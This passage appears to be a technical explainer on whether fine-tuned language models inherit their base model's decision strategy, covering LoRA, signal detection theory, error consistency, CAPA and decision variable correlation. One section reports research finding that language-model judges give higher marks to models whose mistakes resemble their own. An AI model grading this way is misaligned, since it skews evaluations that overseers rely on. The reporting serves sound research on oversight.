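# Whether fine-tuned models inherit their base model's task decision strategy

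## What it would mean to inherit a decision strategy

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network, usually for a narrower purpose, after a long first round of general training. The network before fine-tuning is the base model, or parent, and the network after it is the fine-tuned model, or child. Models fine-tuned separately from the same parent are siblings. A child starts with its parent's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. Fine-tuning may preserve or replace the parent's decision strategy, which is its way of deciding individual cases. The child inherits the strategy if fine-tuning preserves it.

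If fine-tuned models inherit their base model's decision strategy, people who rely on them can still learn about them from tests of the base model and lists of its known faults. Otherwise, each fine-tuned model needs its own tests. Some faults do seem to be inherited. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied the tendency of language models to drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, and found that the components behind it mostly existed before any fine-tuning.

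### What fine-tuning can change

Pretraining, the first round of training, adjusts a language model's weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in large bodies of text. The network has several dozen layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. The answer comes from the final layer's vector at the last position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides this process into two steps, encoding the text in activations and then reading an answer out of them. Fine-tuning can alter either step. How much it can alter them depends first on which weights the developer allows it to change.

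The most restricted method freezes the parent and trains only a new output layer. Every film review then produces the same final vector in the child as in the parent, so the two models can differ only in how they weight that vector's entries and where they set the cut-off between answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it can alter both how the model encodes the review, at any layer, and how it turns that encoding into an answer.

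Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between the two in cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here r is the rank, a small number chosen in advance, and α is a scaling constant. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning trains mn numbers, while LoRA trains r(m + n). With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the child computes exactly what the parent computes until training changes B.

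The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much of the base model survives fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce. LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, often introduced strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix, whereas full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to existing directions. LoRA models still tended to forget less of their pretraining, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. This was not always the case, and LoRA models trained with different settings of α and the learning rate generalised very differently beyond the new task despite nearly identical accuracy on it.

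Fine-tuning methods also differ in their training signal. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example dialogues; one public collection, the Tülu 3 mixture, has about 939,000 of them. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers can apply any of these methods to all the weights or through adapters. None of them needs a new output layer, because the model still answers in words.

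Researchers disagree about what such training does to the parent's decisions. According to an influential view, which Laubrock credits to Zhou and colleagues, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages mainly teach it a format and a style. On that view, a child should keep most of its parent's judgements. One result from Gupta and colleagues partly fits this view but also shows its limits. They tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant dialogues, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the tuned model then followed such hints about as often as, or more often than, a child trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture. The base model already had the components of this behaviour, but the behaviour in chat format was new.

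*TuCo* (2025) offers an idealised picture of how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained network consists of a set of circuits, small sub-networks that each do one job, and that every layer adds the circuits' outputs to a running vector x. Fine-tuning then adds further circuits:

next x = x + (outputs of the pretrained circuits) + (outputs of the added circuits)

In this picture, the fine-tuned model keeps all of its parent's circuits. But the added circuits change x, so from the next layer on the old circuits receive different inputs, and the final answer can change. The decomposition is informal, but it illustrates how a model can keep its parent's circuits and still make different decisions, even if real networks don't divide so neatly.

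### The parts of a decision

Take a single task: a model sees a film review and must answer "positive" or "negative". One review is an item, or trial, and every model under comparison sees it in identical form. The vector of activations that a network produces for the review at a given layer is its representation of that item, written h. A linear readout multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results:

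z = w · h

The weights w define a direction in activation space, called the decision axis. The review's position along this axis, z, is the decision variable. A glowing review might have a z of 3, a hostile one −3 and a lukewarm one near zero. The model answers "positive" when z exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. This scheme comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that distinguishes an observer's ability to tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from their readiness to give one answer rather than the other (the criterion).

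Pretrained language models appear to contain and use an axis of this kind for reviews before any fine-tuning. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied the GPT-2 and Pythia model families. They generated short reviews from a template, varying adjectives and verbs such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated", and looked for the direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones. Five methods gave broadly similar directions. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations using labelled examples. When they erased this direction from a model's activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on a standard set of real film reviews.

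A probe is a fitted readout, but a language model also has a built-in readout. Its last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is a weighted sum of the final activations. Laubrock uses this kind of difference, in log-probabilities, as the decision variable for a model's own answers. The fitted and built-in readouts may not agree, which matters for any test of inheritance.

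A model's decision strategy is the order in which it places items, from clearly one answer to clearly the other. Its mechanism is the cues it relies on and the computation that combines them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, use "decision strategy" in roughly this sense, but Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, treat "strategy" as a synonym for "algorithm", which is closer to mechanism.

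### Why equal accuracy does not settle the question

Suppose a parent and a child model each judge 100 reviews and each get 80 right. Their 20 errors may fall on different reviews. If both get the same k reviews wrong, then at least one model is wrong on 40 − k reviews, and both are right on the remaining 60 + k. They agree in correctness on those 60 + k reviews and on the k shared errors, for a total of 60 + 2k. Agreement therefore ranges from 60 reviews, when they share no errors, to 100, when they share all 20.

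If two models each answer 80 of 100 items correctly, they can match in correctness (both right or both wrong) on anywhere from 60 to 100 items. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to match on 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this chance level. When there are only two possible answers, models that match in correctness also give the same answer. With three or more, two models can both be wrong but give different answers.

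Real models with similar scores can behave in nearly opposite ways. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models must decide whether to call an external tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on cases that need the tool and the accuracy on cases that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models distinguished cases that needed the tool from those that didn't about equally well, but had different thresholds for calling it.

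### Same answers, same ordering, same mechanism

"Inheritance" can therefore mean that a child gives the parent's answers, that it orders items as the parent does, or that it uses the same internal mechanism. An invented example shows how the first two meanings differ. The numbers are decision variables for five reviews, of which the top three are actually positive.

| Review | Parent | Child A | Child B |
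|---|---|---|---|
| "A triumph from start to finish" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| "Slow at first, then gripping" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| "Not bad, all told" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| "Handsome but empty" | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| "Two hours I want back" | −2.8 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| Criterion | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Child A gives every review the same score as the parent but applies a stricter criterion. It labels only the triumph positive, so it disagrees with the parent on two of the five reviews. Child B gives the same answers as the parent but ranks the reviews differently. The triumph is now its least certain positive, and the two negative reviews have swapped places. Comparing answers would suggest that Child B inherited the parent's strategy perfectly and Child A inherited it poorly. Decision variable correlation, which correlates two models' decision variables item by item within each class, would lead to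 the opposite conclusion.

Dong and colleagues trained models close to Child A. They took four models, including Qwen3-8B, and "steered" each one by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it ran, which made it readier to act. They then used LoRA adapters to train an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered version's answers. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the parent in this case was not just a pretrained network. The test questions asked whether it was wise to use a certain tool in a given physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and a rule gave each question an evidence score from −3 to +3. The original Qwen3-8B began to answer "yes" more often than "no" at an estimated score of +2.33. The trained copy did so at −2.11, while its sensitivity did not change significantly.

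On five other benchmarks, a criterion-independent measure of how well the models separated the two kinds of case also stayed practically constant. This is good evidence that the criterion moved, but it doesn't show that the ranking of individual items stayed the same. The measure depends only on how often an item of one class ranks above an item of the other, so Child B, with its reshuffled ranking inside each class, would score exactly as well as the parent.

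Fine-tuning can also change the ordering while keeping the information behind it. Laubrock asked the base model Apertus 1.5 8B whether negated statements were true, for example "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the probe did as well as before, and the model's answers ranked the statements correctly.

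Showing that two models share a mechanism is harder, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that return the same sorted list for every input. Quicksort divides a list around a chosen element and repeats the procedure on each part, while Mergesort sorts the two halves separately and then merges them.

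In the review task, suppose the parent bases its answers on a review's wording, and the child is fine-tuned on reviews that each end with a mark out of ten. The child may come to rely on the mark alone. If it does, parent and child will give the same answers on test reviews whose marks match their wording, and only a test that removes the marks or makes them contradict the wording will reveal the difference.

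Geirhos and colleagues add that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. This holds only if the criterion counts as part of the strategy. Otherwise, Child A is a counterexample, because shifting the criterion alone can produce different errors from the same computation.

A mechanism can persist while answers change. Gupta and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their hint-free state undid most of the answer changes that hints had caused. When they copied the base model's weights for some of these heads into the fine-tuned model, its tendency to follow hints barely changed. The difference between the two models therefore did not lie in the copied weights, and they conclude that later training seems to alter when and how strongly a model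 uses a circuit it already had. Their evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, and a copied head still receives its inputs from the fine-tuned model's other layers.

All three claims are also causal. A fine-tuned model inherits a strategy only if it has that strategy because of its base model. Unrelated models often agree more than chance would predict, so high agreement alone does not establish inheritance.

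## Agreement measured from answers

The simplest test of inheritance uses only the two models' answers. A researcher gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same items, marks each answer right or wrong, and counts how often the marks match. The test needs no access to weights or activations, so it works even for models available only through an online interface.

Geirhos and colleagues based the standard measure, error consistency, on an older idea from perception research. David Green argued in 1964 that perception researchers should predict both people's average accuracy and their responses to individual stimuli. He expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models of perception once they were advanced enough.

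### How error consistency works

The calculation starts from the observed overlap, the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their marks match on e of n items, then

observed = e/n

The chance level worked out earlier for two models at 80% generalises to any pair of accuracies. If the parent is right on a share p of the items, the child is right on a share q, and their errors fall independently, the overlap to expect is

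expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares the excess over this chance level with the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 when the marks match on every item, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often.

For the two models at 80%, the expected overlap was 0.68. If they share 12 of their 20 errors on 100 items, their marks match on 84 items and κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it produced the rest independently. A child with a kappa of 0.5 therefore behaves as if it copied half its answers from its parent.

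### Networks and people in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether neural networks recognise images the way people do. They compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 10 people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included outlines, filled silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

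On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. On the outlines, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had a kappa of 0.79 despite their quite different designs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely used different strategies, while the networks' strategies were fairly similar to one another.

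These results come from an earlier generation of networks, which were much less accurate than people on such pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on six kinds of artificial image distortion and found that the best ones matched or beat the best human participants. The 2020 study still matters for fine-tuned models because its two main findings show that kappa can understate how alike models are when their accuracy differs and overstate it when they share a bias.

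### When the child is more accurate than the parent

Developers often fine-tune a model to make it more accurate at a task. Suppose the parent is right on 70 of 100 items and the child on 90, and the child keeps every one of the parent's correct answers. Fine-tuning has repaired 20 of the parent's 30 errors and broken nothing. The two models are both right on 70 items and both wrong on 10, so the observed overlap is 0.80. The expected overlap is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which gives

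κ = (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.41

A child with 90% accuracy can score no higher than 0.41 against this parent, because at least 20 of the 100 marks must differ. Readers who don't know this limit may take 0.41 as a sign of only moderate resemblance.

This ceiling depends on the two accuracies as well as on the gap between them. In each row below, the child is 20 points more accurate than the parent and keeps all of the parent's correct answers.

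| Parent's accuracy | Child's accuracy | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Klein and colleagues proved that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models is perfect, as in the bottom row, no matter how well the other performs. When both are perfect, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

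Both cases occur in the invented film-review example. The parent labels all five reviews correctly. Child A, with its stricter criterion, gets three right and has a kappa of 0 with the parent. Child B, with its reshuffled ranking, also gets all five right, so its kappa is undefined.

Qian and colleagues derived a ceiling that depends only on the accuracy gap, d. Call the average of the two accuracies m, so that the accuracies are m − d/2 and m + d/2. The marks must differ on at least a share d of the items, so

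observed ≤ 1 − d

Putting the two accuracies into the formula for the expected overlap gives

expected = 2m² − 2m + 1 − d²/2

For a fixed observed overlap below 1, kappa is highest when the expected overlap is lowest. That happens at m = 1/2, where the expected overlap is (1 − d²)/2. Substituting both limits into the formula for kappa gives

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For a gap of 0.2 this is 0.64/1.04, or 0.62. Two models can reach that value only if their accuracies lie evenly around 50%, as in the top row of the table. The general bound is therefore generous to the models that people usually fine-tune. When both accuracies are known and p is the lower one, the exact ceiling is

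κ_max = 2p(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

which gives 0.14/0.34 = 0.41 for the parent at 70% and the child at 90%.

Rescaling kappa between the lowest and highest values that the accuracies allow, as Veli Safak proposed in 2020, would give the child at 90% a perfect 1, but it would not establish that the child decides as its parent does. A different child could copy the parent's answers on a random third of the items and answer all the others correctly by an unrelated method. It would be wrong on 30% of the copied third, which is 10% of all items, and it would keep every correct answer of the parent. Its overlap with the parent, its accuracy and its kappa would all match the first child's, so right and wrong marks can't distinguish a child that improved on its parent's strategy from one that mostly replaced it.

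The ceiling also changes how to interpret the 2020 results. On the outlines, people were right about 87% of the time on average and the networks about 23%, so kappa can't exceed roughly 0.09, even if a network's correct answers all fall on pictures that the person also got right. On the cue-conflict images, where people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 was right on 18%, the ceiling is about 0.12, and the reported 0.07 is more than half of that. The low values therefore show little beyond the networks' much lower accuracy and are weak evidence about whether people and networks used different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues noted in an appendix that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

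Networks trained to rely more on shape agreed more with people on the cue-conflict images, and kappa reached 0.20 for the network with the strongest preference for shape. But the scoring counted only the shape category as correct, so a network that switches from texture to shape will tend to score as more accurate. Higher accuracy raises the maximum kappa the network can reach, so the higher kappa need not mean that its individual errors became more like people's.

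### A shared leaning towards one answer

Bias can distort kappa in the opposite direction. Suppose two models classify 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, and both are biased towards "positive". Each classifies 45 of the positive reviews correctly but only 25 of the negative ones. Within each class, the two models' errors are independent.

If two models each classify 90% of 50 positive reviews and 50% of 50 negative reviews correctly, and their errors are independent within each group, the expected number of matches is 41 on the positive reviews (50 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)) and 25 on the negative ones, or 66 in total. The kappa formula uses only each model's overall accuracy of 70%, which gives 58 expected matches. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.19, entirely because both models favour "positive". If one model favoured "positive" and the other favoured "negative" equally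 strongly, kappa would be −0.19. Kappa is 0 for each group when it is computed separately for positive and negative reviews.

Qian and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with ten classes and 100 items in each. Their two simulated observers gave each item a score of 1 for its true class and 0 for the others, plus random noise. The researchers then added the same bias to both observers' scores, for example 0.1 for the first class and 0.2 for the second, and varied its strength. The shared bias inflated kappa but did not change the correlation between the observers' pre-bias scores.

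Qian and colleagues argue that a bias of this kind explains why the networks in the 2020 study agreed so closely. The networks had learned to choose among 1,000 fine-grained ImageNet classes, but the experiment used 16 broad categories. Geirhos and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each category by averaging the probabilities of the fine-grained classes within it. Qian and colleagues found that, with this method, the networks' answers to the outlines strongly favoured certain categories.

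They then replaced the averaging rule with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier, on the activations in each network's penultimate layer. They fitted it on four fifths of the images at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth. The new answers were more accurate and less concentrated on a few categories, and the kappas between networks fell significantly. On a separate set of images, they derived decisions in the same way from networks and from recordings of two monkeys' visual cortex. The average kappa there was 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between the monkeys, so the networks no longer looked unusually alike.

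This is reasonable evidence that the choice of decoder inflated the earlier agreement. It doesn't measure how much of the fall was due to bias, because the new decoder also changed the networks' accuracy and replaced their own output with the answers of a newly fitted classifier. Not everyone accepts the criticism of the averaging rule. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule optimal, and Li and colleagues still used it in 2025 because they think it offsets the unequal number of fine-grained classes in each category.

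A fine-tuned model may inherit a bias from its base model. If both tend to answer "positive", that shared bias is a feature of the criterion, and kappa mixes it with agreement about individual reviews. If fine-tuning moves the criterion, as it did for Dong and colleagues, kappa may fall even when the two models still rank the reviews in the same order.

### How many items a comparison needs

Kappa depends heavily on errors, and accurate models make few, so a handful of items can change the result considerably. Researchers still often reported kappa without a margin of error.

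Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to get a confidence interval for kappa. From a test with n items, the researcher draws n items at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both models' marks for each drawn item. The researcher computes kappa for the sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the resulting kappa values is the 95% confidence interval.

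When the parent scores 70% and the child 90%, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.22 to 0.60 with 100 items and about 0.35 to 0.47 with 1,000. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly the size of the difference between human–human and human–network agreement in an influential 2021 benchmark. Small tests of very accurate models also gave kappas that were too low on average, because some small samples contain no errors by one of the models, and kappa is then 0 regardless of the other model's answers.

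They advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, without exceeding 90%. They also recommend that the reference observer be right on half the items where possible. Kappa then equals the share of copied answers, whatever the other observer's accuracy. If the parent is the reference, this means choosing a kind of question that it gets right about half the time. Selecting individual questions because the parent failed them would distort the comparison, since the selection would depend on the errors being studied.

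Klein and colleagues applied the method to Model-vs-Human, a 2021 benchmark that ranked 52 networks by how closely their errors resembled people's across 17 kinds of image distortion, with 160 to 640 images in each test condition. They resampled its data 10,000 times. People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, and the overall order of the networks was fairly stable. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data did not support the finer distinctions in rank.

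Klein and colleagues found a similar problem in Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that rates networks by their resemblance to the brain and uses error consistency as one component. A vision network trained to match images with captions came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The Brain-Score intervals are themselves estimates because the researchers had to simulate the models' individual answers, which the leaderboard had not stored.

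*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people on silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. These agreement scores (kappa) come from only 80 images, less than a tenth of the recommended number, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain. Under this formula too, a model that made no errors would score 0, although Athreya and Malladi say that accuracy does not constrain kappa.

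Klein and colleagues also offer a significance test. It simulates many pairs of independent observers with the measured accuracies and counts how often their kappa is at least as far from zero as the real one. This test is easy for a parent and child to pass, because two models that share most of their training are unlikely to be independent. A significant result also doesn't measure how much of the parent's strategy the child keeps.

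### Which wrong answer, and how confidently

Error consistency counts a parent and child model as agreeing even when they choose different wrong options. This discards evidence of inheritance, since a child that repeats its parent's wrong answer resembles the parent more closely than a child that chooses a different wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that keeps this information and also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that both would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average over all questions:

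observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

For the expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA assumes that unrelated models would spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. If every question has K options,

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(K − 1)

CAPA has the same form as kappa, (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). It equals error consistency when there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them.

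Suppose a parent and child model both answer the same 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and get the other 20 wrong. Error consistency is 1, whichever wrong options they choose. If each model puts all its probability on the option it chooses, CAPA is also 1 when their wrong answers match on all 20 questions. When their wrong answers differ on all 20, the observed agreement is 0.80, the expected agreement is about 0.65, and CAPA falls to 0.42.

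Because CAPA uses probabilities, an exact copy of a model may score well below 1 when compared with the original. Suppose a model always gives 0.7 to the correct one of two options. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which equals its expected agreement, so its CAPA is 0. If it gives the correct option 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, its CAPA with itself is 0.19. Tests of inheritance that use CAPA should therefore start by computing the parent's score with itself, because an unchanged child would get that score.

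Goel and colleagues mainly studied how language models grade one another. They asked nine models to judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions, without giving them the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

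They also compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They averaged each model's similarity only over models from other developers, to keep shared lineage from affecting the result. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. A capable parent model and its child should therefore agree to some extent even without inheritance, and more so as capability increases.

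In another experiment, they fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models became more accurate than the smaller ones, and they gained most on tasks where the two models in a pair had made different mistakes before fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of each larger model on the correct answers.

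The student got 71.9% of new questions right when its sibling was right and its teacher was wrong, but only 42.2% when its teacher was right and its sibling was wrong. In both groups, whether the student was right or wrong matched its sibling's result more often than its teacher's, although all its fine-tuning data had come from the teacher. Goel and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar questions the student tends to fall back on what it learned before fine-tuning. That would be a form of inheritance from the shared parent, though the questions that the sibling got wrong may have been harder for any model of that size.

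## Agreement measured from internal decision variables

A model's answer shows which side of the criterion an item fell on, but not how far from it. Two models may both label a review "positive" even though one model's decision variable was far from the criterion and the other's was close to it. Decision variable correlation (DVC) compares the two models' decision variables item by item. Researchers can estimate DVC from the models' answers if they assume a particular shape for the distribution of the decision variables, or they can read the decision variables out of the models' activations.

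### One observer, then two

Signal detection theory starts from the fact that items of the same class differ. A model's decision variable is higher on average for positive reviews than for negative ones, but both groups spread out around their averages, and they usually overlap. The standard version of the theory assumes that both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Let H be the share of positive reviews that the model calls "positive" and F the share of negative reviews that it calls "positive". Then

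d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A model with H = 93% and F = 31% also has a d′ of about 2, since 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, but its criterion lies half a standard deviation lower. Its accuracy is 81% instead of 84%, even though it separates the two kinds of review equally well.

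*Decision-variable correlation* (Sebastian and Geisler, 2018) extended the theory to two observers who judge the same items. The observers can be two people, a person and a model, or one person on two occasions. Six numbers describe their joint performance: a d′ and a criterion for each observer, and a correlation between the observers' decision variables for each of the two classes. The correlation for positive reviews, for example, is high if both observers find the same reviews most clearly positive.

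Sebastian and Geisler tried the framework on a standard laboratory task, in which people look for a faint target in random visual noise. Two people's decision variables correlated more strongly when the target was present than when it was absent, and more strongly when the target had higher contrast. These patterns allowed them to reject many existing models of the task. A single correlation for the whole task would have hidden the difference between target-present and target-absent trials.

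They also compared people with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the image. An observer's efficiency is the square of the ratio of its d′ to the ideal observer's. People's DVCs with the ideal observer were approximately the square root of their efficiency, as a popular class of models predicts. This prediction follows if a person's decision variable equals the ideal observer's plus independent noise. Let σ² be the variance of the ideal observer's decision variable within a class and τ² the variance of the noise. The noise widens both distributions without moving their averages, so it multiplies d′ by σ/√(σ² + τ²), which is therefore the square root of efficiency. The correlation between the two decision variables is the same fraction.

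The derivation also applies to a parent and its child. If fine-tuning only adds noise to the parent's decision variable, the DVC falls below 1 even though the child relies on the same cues as the parent. A moderate DVC therefore doesn't prove that the child has learned a new way of deciding.

### Recovering a correlation from choices

The correlation between two graded decision variables can be inferred from yes-or-no answers. Each positive review can be represented as a point on a graph, with the parent's decision variable on the horizontal axis and the child's on the vertical axis. The two models' criteria divide the graph into four quadrants, and their answers determine how many points lie in each. If the decision variables are unrelated, the points form a round cloud. If they are closely related, the points form a narrow band along the diagonal, and most lie in the two quadrants where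 the models agree. Once the criteria are known, each possible correlation implies a different amount of agreement, so the observed agreement identifies the correlation.

The calculation is simplest when each model answers "positive" to exactly half the items in a class. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the share of items on which both models answer "positive" is then

both = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

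Suppose a parent and child each label 150 of 300 difficult positive reviews "positive", and 100 of those reviews are the same. The overlap is a third of the 300 reviews, so arcsin(ρ) = 2π(1/3 − 1/4) = π/6, and ρ = 0.5. If their decision variables were unrelated, the overlap would be about 75 reviews.

Other criteria have no such simple formula, but a computer can search for the correlation ρ that makes the observed proportions of agreement most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. DiMattina and Baker (2019) used this method in *Modeling second-order boundary perception* to compare people with a neural network model of how they judge the tilt of a boundary between two textures.

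These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the decision variables are normally distributed, but a good fit to the models' answers is no evidence for that assumption. Within each class, the answers give three independent proportions, namely how often each model answers "positive" and how often both do. The two classes together give six proportions, and the theory has six unknowns, so it can fit almost any set of answers exactly.

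Estimating decision-variable correlation (DVC) from choices also requires items that both models find difficult. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, White and Burge (2025) had three people judge which of two small patches of natural scenery looked nearer. They chose the differences in depth so that, in the easier condition, people gave one of the answers from 10% to 90% of the time. Rates of 0% and 100% would give no information about DVC, because when an observer always gives the same answer, we can't tell which items came close to the criterion.

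Fine-tuned models often come close to such rates. Suppose a parent and child each misclassify 5 of 100 positive reviews. If they share one error, the estimated DVC is about 0.42, and if they share two, it is about 0.71. One more shared error therefore changes the estimate from a moderate resemblance to a strong one. The conference abstract *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) reports that estimates from behaviour are reliable at sample sizes typical of experiments. But perception experiments usually use difficult tasks, so the estimates may not be reliable for a highly accurate model on an easy test.

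White and Burge showed every pair of patches twice to separate variation caused by the images from variation caused by noise inside the observer. Only variation caused by the images can make two people agree, so internal noise limits the DVC between them. A neural network that runs without random sampling has practically no internal noise, since it computes the same activations each time it receives the same review. Its decision variable varies within a class only because the reviews differ.

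### Reading the decision variable from activations

A researcher with access to activations doesn't have to reconstruct graded values from yes-or-no answers, which makes estimates more precise. For 400 items in a class and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.04 with graded values and about 0.06 with choices. The figure for choices assumes the best case, where each model answers "positive" half the time. Even then, a researcher using choices would need almost three times as many items for the same precision. Graded values are also available when a model makes no errors.

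Qian and colleagues developed a procedure for this, which they designed for images but which needs only vectors and class labels. To compare two models, or a model and a brain:

1. Choose two classes, such as cats and dogs, and present the same items from both classes to the two models. Record each model's activations at one layer.
2. Reduce each model's activations to 25 principal components.
3. In each model separately, use linear discriminant analysis to find the axis that best separates the two classes.
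4. Project every item onto each model's axis, which gives the item one decision variable per model.
5. Correlate the two models' decision variables across the items of the first class, and then across the items of the second.
6. Repeat this for every pair of classes, and average all the correlations.

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a model's activations vary most across items, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first 25 components replaces each item's thousands of activations with 25 numbers. The networks in the study had between about a thousand and ten million activations at the chosen layer, but each pair of classes had 800 images. With more activations than images, infinitely many directions can separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. These directions order the images differently,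 so an unlucky choice could produce a low correlation between two models with the same underlying representation.

With 25 components, there are far more images than parameters to fit, so the axis is much more stable. However, a discarded component with little variance may still matter for the decision, and this problem grows with the size of the model. In this study, 25 components were enough to separate the pairs of classes with high accuracy in every network and monkey, and accuracy at choosing among all eight classes levelled off early as the number of components rose.

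Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for an axis along which the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. Its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

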